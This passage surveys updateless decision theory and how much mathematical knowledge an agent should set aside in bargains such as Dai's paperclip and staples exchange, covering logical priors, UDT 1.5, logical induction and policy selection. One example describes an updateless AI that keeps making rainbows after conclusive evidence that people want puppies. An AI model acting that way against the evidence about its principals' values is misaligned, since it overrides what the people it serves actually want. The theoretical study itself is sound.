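On Nesov's account of coordination, agents have to ignore only the knowledge they don't have in common. Nesov extended this to all updateless agents at once. They could still use anything that can be worked out by pure inference, because all of them can do so.

All four facts are then shared knowledge, and the paperclip maximizer keeps control in every version unless the impossible pair of maximizers is also counted. But anyone who counts that pair has no obvious reason to leave out a pair for whom the first digit of pi is even, or a pair for whom 1+1 is 3. An agent therefore can't use the rule to decide how much knowledge to set aside until someone has decided which impossible agents count, which was the original problem.

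### What the other party leaves unchanged

*Doubts about Updatelessness* starts from what the agent stands to gain, using the example of a bit that is equally likely to come up 0 or 1. If it is 0, Omega asks you for $1. If it is 1, Omega pays you $2, provided you would have paid on a 0. Before the bit comes up, you can look at an auxiliary bit that matches it 75% of the time.

If you ignore the auxiliary bit and always pay when asked, you can expect

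½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50.

If you look first, you can decide to pay only when the auxiliary bit is 1. That is worth

½ × (¾ × $2 − ¼ × $1) = $0.625.

Looking at the auxiliary bit helps because the deal is bad when that bit is 0. The main bit is then probably 0 too, and a policy of paying loses 25 cents on average.

This only works if Omega leaves the auxiliary bit as it really was when it imagines the main bit coming up 0. If Omega instead always imagines both bits as 0, the plan of paying only after an auxiliary 1 never wins the $2, because Omega imagines you looking at a 0 and refusing. The plan still costs you $1 one time in eight, so it loses 12.5 cents on average. Always paying is still worth 50 cents, but the best plan is now to pay after an auxiliary 0 and refuse after a 1, which is worth 62.5 cents. You have to adopt this plan before you look, because once you have seen a 0, you expect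 to lose 25 cents by sticking to it.

The example generalizes. Let x stand for the information that the other party leaves unchanged and y for what it varies. Let R(π, y) be the reward for following policy π when y happens. Then

Σ P(x) × max over π of E[R(π, y) | x] ≥ max over π of Σ P(x) × E[R(π, y) | x].

On the left, the agent learns x and then picks the best policy for what is still open. On the right, it picks one policy for every x. The left side can't be smaller, for the same reason that free information can't hurt an agent choosing alone. The result assumes that the reward depends only on the policy and y, so nobody rewards or punishes the agent for what it would have done if x had been different. The proof also uses ordinary probabilities, and *Doubts about Updatelessness* acknowledges that the proof doesn't quite apply to mathematical facts.

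If it does carry over approximately, an agent should use every fact that the other party keeps fixed and be updateless about the rest. If a staples maximizer imagines only the millionth digit of pi being different, the paperclip maximizer has no reason to forget the first digit, or that 10,000 is even. With some effort, the staples maximizer might imagine those two facts being different instead, and the paperclip maximizer should then set those aside.

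Setting aside 1+1=2 may leave no coherent situation to imagine. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes a program that chooses its policy by a standard operation on matrices called singular-value decomposition. It makes no sense to ask what this program would do if matrices had no such decomposition. An agent that adds up expected utilities depends on 1+1=2 in the same way.

This rule is also justified, because an agent should care about exactly the differences that affect what it receives. But the paperclip maximizer can't apply the rule without knowing how the staples maximizer imagines the other world, which may depend on details of the staples maximizer's program.

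### Facts that are hard to prove

Readers of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggested that a logical coin must be harder to work out than simple facts about the agent. The millionth digit of pi passes this test, and the other three facts fail. The test resembles the rule about the agent's own past ignorance, since an agent will usually have worked out the easy facts before anyone offers it a bargain.

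Most mathematical facts, however, fall between these four. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski imagines a counterfactual mugging that depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. An agent could quickly improve its guess in many ways, and Demski asks how many of them it should use.

The amount of knowledge set aside can change whether paying is the better policy. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if a particular number of about 100 digits isn't prime, and pays $10,000 if it is. Paying the $100 is then the better policy if the chance that the number is prime is above 1 in 101.

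| What the agent lets itself use | Chance that the number is prime | Value of the policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number's size | about 1 in 230 | −$56 |
| Also that it is odd | about 1 in 115 | −$12 |
| Also that 3 doesn't divide it | about 1 in 77 | +$32 |
| A full test, which shows that it isn't prime | 0 | −$100 |

As the agent lets itself know more, it should refuse, refuse, pay and then refuse again. Everything in the first three rows is trivial to check, so a rule about hard proofs would presumably allow all of it. But many more quick checks follow, each a little slower than the last. Demski concludes that there is no apparent line between being too updateless and not updateless enough.

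### How Omega picked the fact

Some readers thought the difficulty of the fact didn't matter. One commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* imagined Omega saying that it would have paid $100 if the second prime number were 4, but only to someone who would pay $1 if it weren't. (The second prime is 3.) The commenter thought an agent should use its real uncertainty about Omega to ask how Omega came to choose that statement, rather than try to forget what it knows about primes.

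A similar exchange took place in the comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* One commenter, playing Omega, offered a reward if the 10^10-th digit of pi was 0, 2 or 5. The commenter had chosen these numbers by counting fingers and the positions of letters in the alphabet. Another replied that if the numbers were really chosen this way, they would give the reward a probability of 0.3, and would do the same for the tenth digit.

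Under this rule, 1+1=2 could serve as a good coin. If Omega picks sums from a list in which half are true and half are false, an agent that always pays will do well over many requests, including some about trivial sums. A commenter who accepted the rule said they would keep a fair bargain even over 2+2=5.

The rule is attractive because nobody has to suspend their knowledge of mathematics. The gains come from other requests, which really happen. But the agent still has to decide how much to forget about Omega, because if it knows enough about how Omega works, it can predict which statement Omega will pick. The reader who proposed the rule didn't know whether one should keep rewinding to the initial conditions of the universe. Slepnev objected that the rule gives no answer if you care about only one world and Omega's program in that world always uses the millionth digit of pi, because then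 Omega never picked anything.

### Using every calculation and ignoring only observations

The simplest limit would be to set aside no mathematical knowledge at all. In 2024 a reader of Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposed that an agent should use everything it computes and be updateless only about what it observes. It would pay Omega if the deal depended on a coin toss, but refuse if it depended on a digit the agent had worked out. The reader argued that such an agent never has an incentive to avoid thinking clearly, and can still cooperate in the problems involving predictors that are common in real life.

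Under this rule, the agent does badly if people often offer it bargains over logical coins. The reader didn't expect such offers to be common, and added that an agent that saw one coming could build another agent to accept it. In saying so, the reader acknowledged that the rule isn't reflectively consistent, but accepted this because the alternative looked so messy.

Soto objected that no sharp line separates computation from observation. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that one can't cleanly divide statements that are true by meaning alone from those that depend on experience. Soto wasn't sure that this causes problems in practice and was willing to assume that very capable agents would all divide their knowledge in the same way. The reader answered that one can define the line without settling Quine's question. An agent has a prior over possible universes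 and an input channel. Whatever comes through the channel is observation, and whatever the agent works out internally is computation. Another commenter added that unlimited computing power would remove all uncertainty about mathematics but wouldn't reveal how a coin had landed.

The definition draws a sharp line, but Dai's story shows that the line can be in an odd place. The paperclip maximizer learns the digit twice, once when Omega announces it and once from its internal calculator. The announcement is an observation, so until the paperclip maximizer runs the calculator, it should be willing to hand over the universe. Once it has run the calculator, it should keep the universe. If it had used a pocket calculator instead, the result would be another observation, and it should still hand the universe over. It is hard to believe that 10^10 paperclips should depend on whether the calculator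 is inside or outside the agent.

The table shows what an agent would do with each fact under the rules so far. "Set aside" means the agent judges the exchange as if it didn't know the fact, and so honours the deal.

| What the agent sets aside | Millionth digit of pi | First digit of pi | 10,000 is even | 1+1=2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What its designer didn't know | Set aside, unless the designer had looked it up | Use | Use | Use |
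| What it was once ignorant of itself | Set aside if it learned the digit later | Use if it always knew | Use if it always knew | Use |
| What the actual parties don't share | Use | Use | Use | Use |
| What the actual and impossible parties don't share | Set aside | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| What the other party varies | Set aside if the other party varies it | Set aside if the other party varies it | Set aside if the other party varies it | Use |
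| What is harder to prove than its own behaviour | Set aside | Use | Use | Use |
| Facts that Omega picked fairly | Depends on Omega | Depends on Omega | Depends on Omega | Depends on Omega |
| Observations only | Use, once computed | Use | Use | Use |

Only the two rows that depend on impossible parties or on Omega's method leave any room for a bargain over 1+1=2.

### Many small contracts

Nesov has since suggested giving up the single prior from which an agent judges everything. Instead, agents in different states of knowledge would negotiate many contracts, each covering a limited matter. In his example, one agent knows that the 100th digit of pi is odd, a hypothetical second agent "knows" that it is even, and a third doesn't know either way.

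The agent that knows the digit has no reason to deal directly with the hypothetical agent, which it knows is impossible. The ignorant agent does have a reason, because it can't rule the hypothetical agent out. The agent that knows the digit may care about what the ignorant agent wants, perhaps because it was once ignorant itself. The ignorant agent can therefore act as a go-between, and the three can agree on a contract that covers only this digit.

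This helps to explain why the four facts feel so different. Almost anybody could be the go-between for the millionth digit, but the go-between for 1+1=2 would have to be able to negotiate a contract without being able to add one and one. The suggestion doesn't settle how much the informed agent should care about the go-between's wishes when the go-between cares about the impossible world only because it lacks knowledge that the informed agent could supply.

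### The cost of setting aside too much or too little

An agent that sets aside too little knowledge misses good bargains such as the exchange, though it can often avoid the loss by signing a contract or rewriting itself in time.

An agent that sets aside too much knowledge may give away what it has to parties that don't exist. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory), gives an example in which Omega comes back every week. Each time, Omega asks you for another $100 because of the same coin toss, and it would have paid you $10,000 every week if the coin had landed the other way. The argument for paying is just as good in the hundredth week, when your payments reach $10,000, as in the first. Demski suspects many readers will feel foolish by then, and invites anyone who doesn't to imagine a binary digit of pi instead of the coin.

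Another of Demski's examples is Lizard World. Suppose your prior gave you an even chance of being born on Earth or in a world of lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent with this prior will refuse to pay Omega on Earth so as to earn the lizards' reward, however much evidence it has that there are no lizards. A prior that left arithmetic uncertain would presumably make this much worse, because for anything an agent might do, one can imagine an impossible world in which somebody would reward it.

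As a remedy, Demski suggests that an agent may be updateless about a fact for a while but must eventually use it. The paperclip maximizer might then honour deals over the millionth digit for some time after learning it, but it would have known that 1+1=2 for far too long to honour deals over that. An imaginary critic in the essay objects that an agent expecting to change its mind like this will want to bind itself not to. Demski answers that a broad prior contains so much nonsense that no agent should be updateless about all of it. That seems right, but it leaves open how long the agent should wait, and Demski doesn't present the rule as a strict requirement of rationality.

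Macé, Clifton and SMK, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), would let an agent revise its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had overlooked. The agent then follows the policy it now thinks it should have adopted at the outset. They leave mathematical facts for later work, and it isn't obvious how to extend the idea to them. The two maximizers' disagreement is over whether the prior an agent "should have had" includes the millionth digit.

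*Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) shows that the danger also arises outside the examples with Omega and lizards. Suppose an AI starts out thinking it equally likely that people value puppies or rainbows, and will find out which soon after its makers switch it on. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. People also care just as much about what the AI would have made in the world where their values were different. Always making rainbows is then worth ½ × (100 + 100) = 100 on average, while making whatever people turn out to want is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95. An updateless AI will therefore make rainbows even after it has seen conclusive evidence that people want puppies. One commenter replied that rainbows are the right answer on these assumptions.

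Demski would have the two hypotheses bargain. If they can't agree, the AI acts on all its evidence. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximizes the product of each hypothesis's gains over that fallback, so neither can end up worse off. Applied to Dai's problem on its own, this would rule out the exchange, because if the digit is odd, the fallback yields 10^10 paperclips and handing over control yields none. The exchange might be accepted as part of a larger package that also included deals favouring the hypothesis that the digit is odd.

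Setting aside too little knowledge is easier to correct than setting aside too much. An agent that sets aside too little can see what it stands to lose before it learns the next fact, and can act to prevent the loss. If it sets aside too much, it will keep judging its policy from the same bad prior, under which the policy still looks excellent. This is a good reason to lean towards using facts the agent already knows. It doesn't apply to facts the agent has yet to learn, where binding itself in advance may be well worth it.

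### Whether 1+1=2 refutes the principle

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argued that an updateless agent never has to stay ignorant of anything. It learns as usual, then responds to what it has learned in the way its past self would have wanted. A paperclip maximizer that set aside 1+1=2 could still count its paperclips. The example seems absurd partly because one might think the agent has to pretend it can't add.

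But it would also have to work out what its ignorant self would have wanted, and in this example it can't. The exchange is attractive because half of 10^20 is more than half of 10^10, and an agent that treats 1+1=2 as an open question has no reason to trust that comparison or any other arithmetic. Demski says in *Two Types of Updatelessness* that an agent should be ignorant enough to give Omega the money, but not so ignorant that it loses track of the problem and does something random. Someone who doesn't know the millionth digit of pi can still say exactly which deal they would make, but someone who doesn't know that 1+1=2 can't identify any deal to honour.

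The same answer won't work for the first digit of pi or for 10,000, because someone can easily be ignorant of those and still understand a bet. But honouring a bet about them isn't always absurd. If a person who has never heard of pi bets that its first digit is even, they should pay when somebody tells them it is 3, however obvious the answer is. It would be absurd for someone who has known the digit since school to pay up on a bet they never made. The objection is to being bound by a deal that nobody was in a position to make, and it applies equally to the millionth digit if the agent has always known it.

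The example therefore refutes the widest form of the principle, which covers every fact an agent knows. It doesn't refute the narrower principle that an agent should honour the deals it would have wanted at a time when it really was ignorant and could understand them. It also doesn't count against setting aside only what the other party actually varies. Both narrower versions exclude 1+1=2 for reasons other than avoiding this counterexample.

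Their boundaries are still vague, as the prime number shows. Vagueness alone isn't a reason to reject a principle, since people manage without knowing exactly when a child becomes old enough to keep a promise. But it is more serious in bargaining, because two agents that draw the line in different places may each think the other has broken the deal. The narrower principle also gives the staples maximizer much less than it asked for. It binds the paperclip maximizer to the exchange only if there was a time when the paperclip maximizer understood Omega's rules but didn't yet know the digit, and in Dai's story there was no such time.

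## Designing an agent that keeps an early state of mathematical ignorance

A builder could make an agent honour deals like the exchange, even if the agent was never ignorant itself, by having it judge its policies from a fixed state of ignorance however much mathematics it learns later. Slepnev wrote in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* that such an agent should pay in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. But if somebody offers it an ordinary bet on the same digit, it should calculate the digit and bet on the right answer.

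The second requirement rules out the easiest design, an agent that never calculates digits of pi. That agent would pay Omega, but it would also guess at digits it could have worked out in a second. A suitable agent must be able to use the digit without letting it change the weights by which it compares policies. Slepnev suggested that the agent inherit those weights, its logical prior, from creators who lacked the computing power to calculate the digit.

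### Why the prior needs structure

The simplest prior gives every statement a probability of one half. Demski rules this out in *Naturalistic Logical Updates* because a prior needs enough structure to give reasonable results. Suppose there are ten tickets, one for each possible value of a digit of pi, and the ticket with the right value pays $1. An agent with this prior would pay 50 cents for each ticket, spending $5 to get back $1. It would also give a probability of one half to both "if I pay Omega, I lose $100" and "if I pay Omega, I gain $100", so it couldn't compare its options. A useful prior has to leave the digit uncertain but include Omega's rules and simple arithmetic.

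Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano had already found a way to assign probabilities to every consistent theory, where a theory is a set of axioms and whatever follows from them. Their procedure starts with no axioms and goes through all possible statements one by one. If the axioms so far prove a statement or its negation, the procedure skips that statement. Otherwise it picks the statement or its negation at random and adds it to the axioms.

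This has plenty of structure, but it leaves too little uncertain. Any consistent theory that includes the usual axioms of arithmetic proves the true value of the millionth digit of pi, so uncertainty remains only about questions that those axioms can't settle. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an agent with the same limitation. It was updateless about which logical theory it was in, but not about the results of computations, such as digits of pi.

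### Three attempts at the workshop

Slepnev and Christiano therefore had to allow inconsistent theories, such as ordinary arithmetic plus a false claim about the billionth digit of pi. They first tried the same procedure with a weaker test, which accepted any theory with no short proof of a contradiction. Exposing a false digit takes a long calculation, so theories with the wrong digit would pass.

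This procedure can get stuck. The axioms so far may have no short contradiction, but adding the next statement may create one, and so may adding its negation. Slepnev and Christiano considered going back to adjust the earlier probabilities, but gave up the idea because it seemed hard to guarantee that each statement's probability would settle instead of oscillating.

They then tried scoring theories. For every statement, each theory contains either the statement or its negation. A theory's "quality" is the chance that it passes a randomly chosen consistency check, so a consistent theory, which passes every check, has a quality of 1. The quality of a statement is that of the best theory containing it. To decide what would follow if A were true, the agent accepts B if "A and B" has the same quality as A. Roughly, this means the most consistent theory containing A also contains B.

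This rule can accept a conclusion and its opposite. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, they can't prove that they are. One can therefore add either "these axioms are consistent" or "these axioms are inconsistent" without creating a contradiction, and both resulting theories have a quality of 1. Under the rule, the axioms would imply both their own consistency and their own inconsistency. An agent that used the rule to predict the results of its actions could get contradictory predictions in the same way.

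The third attempt used proof length, the idea behind the rule of preferring the shorter proof. Imagine a computer that writes proofs at random, with short ones more likely, and throws out the invalid ones. To find the probability that action a leads to result u, the agent looks only at the proofs that derive some result from a, and asks what share of them derive u. If there is one proof for each of two results, with lengths L1 and L2, the first result has probability

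P(L1) / (P(L1) + P(L2)),

where P(L) is the chance of generating a proof of length L. If each extra line halves that chance, a result whose proof is ten lines shorter gets a probability of about 99.9%.

Unlike the scoring rule, this method always gives probabilities that add up to 1 for each action. It also works in an inconsistent theory, because a proof that exploits the contradiction is long and therefore rare. The agent can assign weights to several theories, some in which the digit is odd and some in which it is even, and combine the probabilities they produce.

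### UDT 1.5

One remaining problem was that an agent giving equal weight to "odd" and "even" sees no difference between the two answers to an ordinary bet, so it will pick one without calculating the digit. Slepnev and Christiano solved this with an idea from Dai's UDT2 proposal. In their version, which they called UDT 1.5, the agent chooses a program to run next instead of an action.

Let U be a program that represents the world and returns a utility, and let T1, T2 and so on be the theories, each with a weight. The agent searches for a program B that comes close to maximizing

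Σ u × P(U = u | the agent runs B).

Suppose we draw a theory at random according to the weights, and then a random valid proof in that theory. P(U = u | the agent runs B) is the chance that this proof derives U = u from "the agent runs B", given that it derives some value of U from that assumption. The agent then runs B and does whatever B returns.

The table shows how this meets both of Slepnev's requirements. The agent gives equal weight to a theory in which the digit is odd and one in which it is even. In the ordinary bet, the agent wins $100 for naming the right parity and loses $100 for the wrong one. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even.

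| Problem | Program the agent could run | Result if odd | Result if even | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bet | Answer "odd" | +$100 | −$100 | $0 |
| Ordinary bet | Calculate the digit and answer accordingly | +$100 | +$100 | +$100 |
| Omega's request | Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Omega's request | Calculate the digit and pay only if it is odd | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Omega's request | Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |

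The calculating program wins the ordinary bet even in the theory that has the digit wrong, because a short proof shows that it names whatever the digit is, and only a very long one shows that it doesn't. Calculating doesn't help with Omega's request, because the request already reveals that the digit is even.

UDT 1.5 solves the problem given a suitable prior, as Slepnev put it, but it has no rule for choosing which theories to include or how to weight them. A designer who adds a theory in which the first digit of pi is even will get an agent that honours deals about that digit too. In Dai's problem, the algorithm would also need short proofs that the staples maximizer hands over control in the "even" theory. It isn't obvious that such proofs exist if the staples maximizer is running its own search.

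### Treating one's own proofs like anyone else's

An agent with a logical prior keeps proving theorems, so its design must connect that prior to its later beliefs. Christiano noticed an awkward effect, the "paradox of ignorance". Suppose an agent contains a theorem prover and a second computer runs an identical one. Under some ways of assigning probabilities, the agent's beliefs change differently when its own prover finds a proof than when it learns that the second computer has found one.

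Demski looked for a prior that treats the two alike. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, the prover's results are lists of sentences of which exactly one is true, such as the ten possible values of a digit. Write □S for the statement that there is a proof that exactly one sentence in the list S is true. A prior P has a naturalistic logical update if, for every list S for which there really is such a proof,

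Σ P(φ | □S) = 1,

where the sum runs over the sentences φ in S. In other words, once the agent learns that somebody has proved that exactly one of the sentences is true, its probabilities for them add up to 1, and it makes no difference who found the proof. A list can contain just one sentence. If "the digit is odd" is a theorem, the prior may give it one half to begin with, but must give it 1 on the assumption that it is provable.

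Demski proved that some computable prior has this property and also obeys the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". The construction draws sentences at random and keeps each one that doesn't conflict with those it has already kept. The test for conflict depends only on words like "and", "not" and "it is provable that", and treats everything else, including claims about digits, as blank symbols. A computer can always finish this test. The test also assumes that whatever is provable is true, so once the construction has kept "it is provable that the digit is odd", it can't keep "the digit is not odd". The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that the construction eventually keeps it.

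This avoids the problem that ended the workshop's first attempt. If a sentence and its negation both conflicted with the sentences kept so far, those sentences would already conflict with one another, so the draw can always continue.

In a comment on the result, Slepnev was suspicious of an agent that learns "this is provable" instead of "this is true". Demski replied that an updateless agent doesn't automatically trust what its later self will prove. If its builder had programmed it to accept each new theorem as true, it would want to remove that programming.

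Demski acknowledged several limits of the construction. It isn't clear that the agent's beliefs become coherent overall as it proves more theorems. The agent also doesn't treat a statement as less likely after a long, failed search for a proof, though it should. Ideally, an updateless agent would behave exactly like an ordinary one whenever impossible worlds have no bearing on its choice, but the theorem only suggests that this is possible.

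No computable prior can give every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that no formula of arithmetic can even define a prior that does, because the formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved impossible. When they weaken the requirements in the most natural way, they get probabilities that a formula can define but no computer can calculate. Demski's prior is computable because it can leave a theorem uncertain until it is updated on the fact that a proof exists. That suits an agent that has to start out unsure of the digit.

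### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented a more developed theory of mathematical belief in the same year. It describes an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement of arithmetic and improves those probabilities over time. The algorithm works like a stock market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the statement's probability is the price at which the algorithm will buy or sell the share.

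Meanwhile, a slower process proves theorems one after another. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) explains that an algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader that calculates reasonably fast and risks a limited amount of money can make unlimited profits from it. Suppose a market kept pricing "this digit is odd" at 50 cents for an endless series of digits that a fast program could work out. The program could trade on every digit and its profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually price such digits correctly.

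The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that otherwise somebody could sell you a set of bets that is certain to lose. Demski and colleagues point out that this assumes the bookmaker knows no more than you do. In mathematics it is hard to say what you know, because the consequences of your beliefs vary in how hard they are to work out. Logical induction requires only that nobody can exploit you easily. Its probabilities become fully coherent in the limit, and it comes to give more weight to its future beliefs than to its present ones.

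That makes a logical inductor good at mathematics, but it doesn't make an agent updateless. An agent that acts on the inductor's latest beliefs will refuse Omega once those beliefs include the digit.

### Letting early beliefs decide how to use later ones

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* restores the ignorance by using the inductor twice. The agent first runs the inductor briefly, to stage f(n), where f(n) might be the logarithm of n. It uses the beliefs at that stage to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs as input and returns an action. It then runs the inductor to stage n and follows the policy.

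An agent that uses its early beliefs to choose a policy would, for an ordinary bet, choose one like "name whichever parity my later beliefs support". For Omega's request, it would choose to pay regardless of what it later believes about the digit. This meets the workshop's specification without a list of impossible theories.

Policy selection also avoids a difficulty in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, which proposes a substitute for updatelessness based on trusted axioms about what an agent would have earned by following a different strategy. Those axioms amount to an account of counterlogicals, which nobody has. Under policy selection, the agent evaluates each policy before it has ruled out either value of the digit.

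The result depends heavily on how early the first stage is. Suppose n is 1,000,000 and there are three logical coins, which the inductor settles by stages 10, 500 and 200,000. The table shows what the agent does if each coin has gone against it and Omega asks for payment.

| Early stage | Its number | Easy coin (settled by 10) | Harder coin (settled by 500) | Hardest coin (settled by 200,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
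| Logarithm of n, base 2 | about 20 | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Square root of n | 1,000 | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Half of n | 500,000 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Taking the logarithm twice gives a stage of about 4, which is before the inductor settles any of the coins. But an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because the criterion only limits how much traders can make in the long run. An agent that picks its policy at stage 4 may not understand Omega's offer. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* treats this as a trade-off, in which an agent that honours deals over easier coins must choose its policy with crazier beliefs. The post offers no principle for choosing f and calls the method a "dirty trick".

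One reader asked whether the agent could avoid this by looking for problems like Omega's at the very start and settling them immediately, but its first beliefs aren't good enough to recognize them. Another suggested adding stages, so that the agent uses its very early beliefs to choose how to use its fairly early ones, and then uses those to choose how to use later ones. Soto replied that this gives more protection against learning too much, but leaves the first choice to an even sillier version of the agent.

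At the other extreme, the agent chooses its policy after it learns everything. In *Doubts about Updatelessness*, a bet pays $2 if a bit is 1 and costs $1 if it is 0. An inductor that already knows the bit adopts the policy of paying only if the bit is 1, so it never has to pay, because payment is due only on a 0. As long as Omega can't falsify the inductor's calculation of the bit, the inductor averages $1, twice what it would get by always paying. So early ignorance is useful only against an Omega that can change what the agent believes about the bit.

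### Where no early stage is right

In some problems, no stage of an agent's reasoning is early enough for it to choose the right policy. Suppose an agent's creator switches it on only after checking that its code will make it plant flowers, which the agent dislikes doing but prefers to never existing. Policy selection leads the agent to plant them if it chooses its policy before it has worked out that it exists. But if the creator gives it facts about itself from the outset, it knows too much at every stage and won't plant the flowers.

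The Troll Bridge problem defeats the method for a different reason. Policy-selection agents occasionally experiment by doing something they don't think is best in order to learn what happens. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as an experiment, but not if it crosses for any other reason. If there were a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, the agent would believe it and cross only as an experiment, so the bridge would blow up. The agent can therefore show that if crossing is provably bad, it is bad.

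The logician Martin Löb proved, as Levine also explains, that if a system of arithmetic proves "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can prove the statement itself. The agent therefore concludes that crossing is bad and avoids a bridge it could have crossed safely. If f grows more slowly, the agent still finds the argument, but later. Demski hadn't checked the proof in detail, and one reader doubted that it works.

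How two of these agents would treat each other is largely unknown, and this matters because the exchange is a prisoner's dilemma. Demski guessed that each might cooperate with a slightly higher probability than it expects from the other. Two agents that did this would end up cooperating, although either could gain by cooperating slightly less. Demski also expected the outcome to change a great deal if the agents chose their policies at different stages. For instance, the paperclip maximizer might choose before it knows the digit, and the staples maximizer after. The staples maximizer would then have kept control if the digit had been even, so the paperclip maximizer would give up its universe and get nothing in return.

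### Why mathematics is harder to set aside than observations

An agent that wants to be updateless about coin tosses can do all its thinking at the start. If it expects to see twenty tosses, it can list all 1,048,576 possible sequences with an action for each. Its later selves will know more than the first one did, but they don't need to reason any better, because they only have to look up the action for the sequence they saw.

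An agent's later selves become cleverer as they learn mathematics. Its first self can plan for a result it foresees, such as its calculator showing an odd digit, but it can't list everything that years of reasoning might reveal. It therefore has to hand control to a complicated, more powerful program that it doesn't understand, while ensuring that the program keeps working for the first self. According to *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Garrabrant sees this as closely analogous to AI alignment, with the agent's past self in the position of the people who build an AI.

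Policy selection handles the problem by making the agent's entire later state of belief an input to the policy. Demski and colleagues found a problem with the size of this input. To compare policies, the agent needs a probability for each state of belief it might end up in. But on any given day a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all of tomorrow's prices is far longer than any of them.

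They describe an unpublished remedy by Sam Eisenstat called Bayesian Logical Induction. It adds prices for the long sentences and requires today's price of each statement to equal the average of the prices the agent expects tomorrow:

P(φ today) = Σ P(tomorrow's price list is Q) × (price of φ in Q).

For example, a price of 50 cents today for "the digit is odd" is consistent with an even chance that tomorrow's price will be 90 cents or 10 cents. The agent can then treat its change of mind like an observation and include a response to it in its policy.

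This condition is too weak by itself. An agent whose prices change all the time would still satisfy it if the agent were certain that they would never change. The agent also needs sensible beliefs about what its policies would lead to. Soto and Demski proposed further conditions in 2023, but Demski and colleagues don't consider the resulting version of updateless decision theory a very good one. They now conjecture that a few more conditions would be enough. One is that an agent that believes something about every number should also believe it about numbers too long for it to have considered.

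They also want the agent to follow the rule of using whatever the other party leaves unchanged, which would limit the damage from a terrible prior. But nobody yet knows how to state this rule for mathematical knowledge, because it isn't clear what counts as a single observation.

### Whether the agent would keep its own design

All these designs are meant to achieve reflective consistency. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once from a fixed prior never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They assume that the agent's success depends only on what it does, so it does no better by rewriting itself than by acting as the rewritten agent would. Any policy that involves rewriting then has an equally good counterpart that doesn't.

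This proof does not require the prior to be sensible. The main complaint in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* is that such an agent "may follow a stupid strategy forever" because it was once wrong about mathematics. As a possible repair within updateless decision theory, the essay suggests a prior that makes nearly every commitment look bad until the agent is clever.

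It prefers an alternative called "Son of EDT", after evidential decision theory. This agent uses everything it currently knows to choose a policy and binds itself to that policy from then on. Unlike an agent that uses policy selection, it never goes back to a stage at which it knew less.

This design is the rewriting paperclip maximizer described earlier, and it depends just as much on when the agent rewrites itself. An agent that can change itself from the moment of its creation will do so while it knows almost nothing. The hope expressed in the essay is that the agent would need to do a lot of mathematics before it saw any reason to rewrite itself, and would know more by then. The agent might also go through a series of increasingly obscure changes, because evidential decision theory is not reflectively consistent.

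Demski and colleagues prove a second theorem, for an agent that decides one situation at a time and doesn't know in advance what it will do later. This agent is more realistic, but the theorem needs the strong assumption that the agent already knows how good its best later choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption. If the agent's estimate of that value can be wrong by up to ε, rewriting itself can look better by at most ε, because the other steps in the proof don't magnify the error. The paper also shows that an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of choice and learns from the rewards can make its average error shrink towards zero.

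The result still needs one of several further conditions. One is that the agent's choices in different situations are independent of one another. Another is that the agent commits to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. The agent can check a third, weaker condition for itself, but this condition guarantees the best result only within a limited set of options.

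The theorem also uses the agent's beliefs in a single round to compare keeping the design with changing it, so it doesn't show that the agent would keep paying Omega over a digit it learned between rounds. Dai's paperclip maximizer has no earlier rounds to learn from.

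## The risks of committing before one has thought

An agent that fixes its policy early has to choose it using its early beliefs, which are usually its least accurate. Committing early is more dangerous when the other party is also deciding what to commit to, because each side's best commitment then depends on the other's.

### Whether later choices should depend on what one learns

In 2024 Martín Soto used the game of Chicken to describe the problem as a trade-off. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash, which is the worst result for both.

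In the game of Chicken, a driver could wait to see what the other does, and drive straight on only if the other swerves. This driver never crashes, but an opponent who knows about the plan will drive straight on, knowing that the first driver will swerve. A driver who commits to driving straight on whatever happens may frighten the other into swerving, but will crash if the other has made the same commitment.

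If your actions depend on what you learn, you can respond well to events, but other people can also steer you. Soto thinks this trade-off applies to all information, including digits of pi. Knowing a digit is useful in some situations, while ignoring it keeps deals like the exchange available in others. No general rule determines which matters more, so an agent can only rely on its prior about the situations it is likely to meet.

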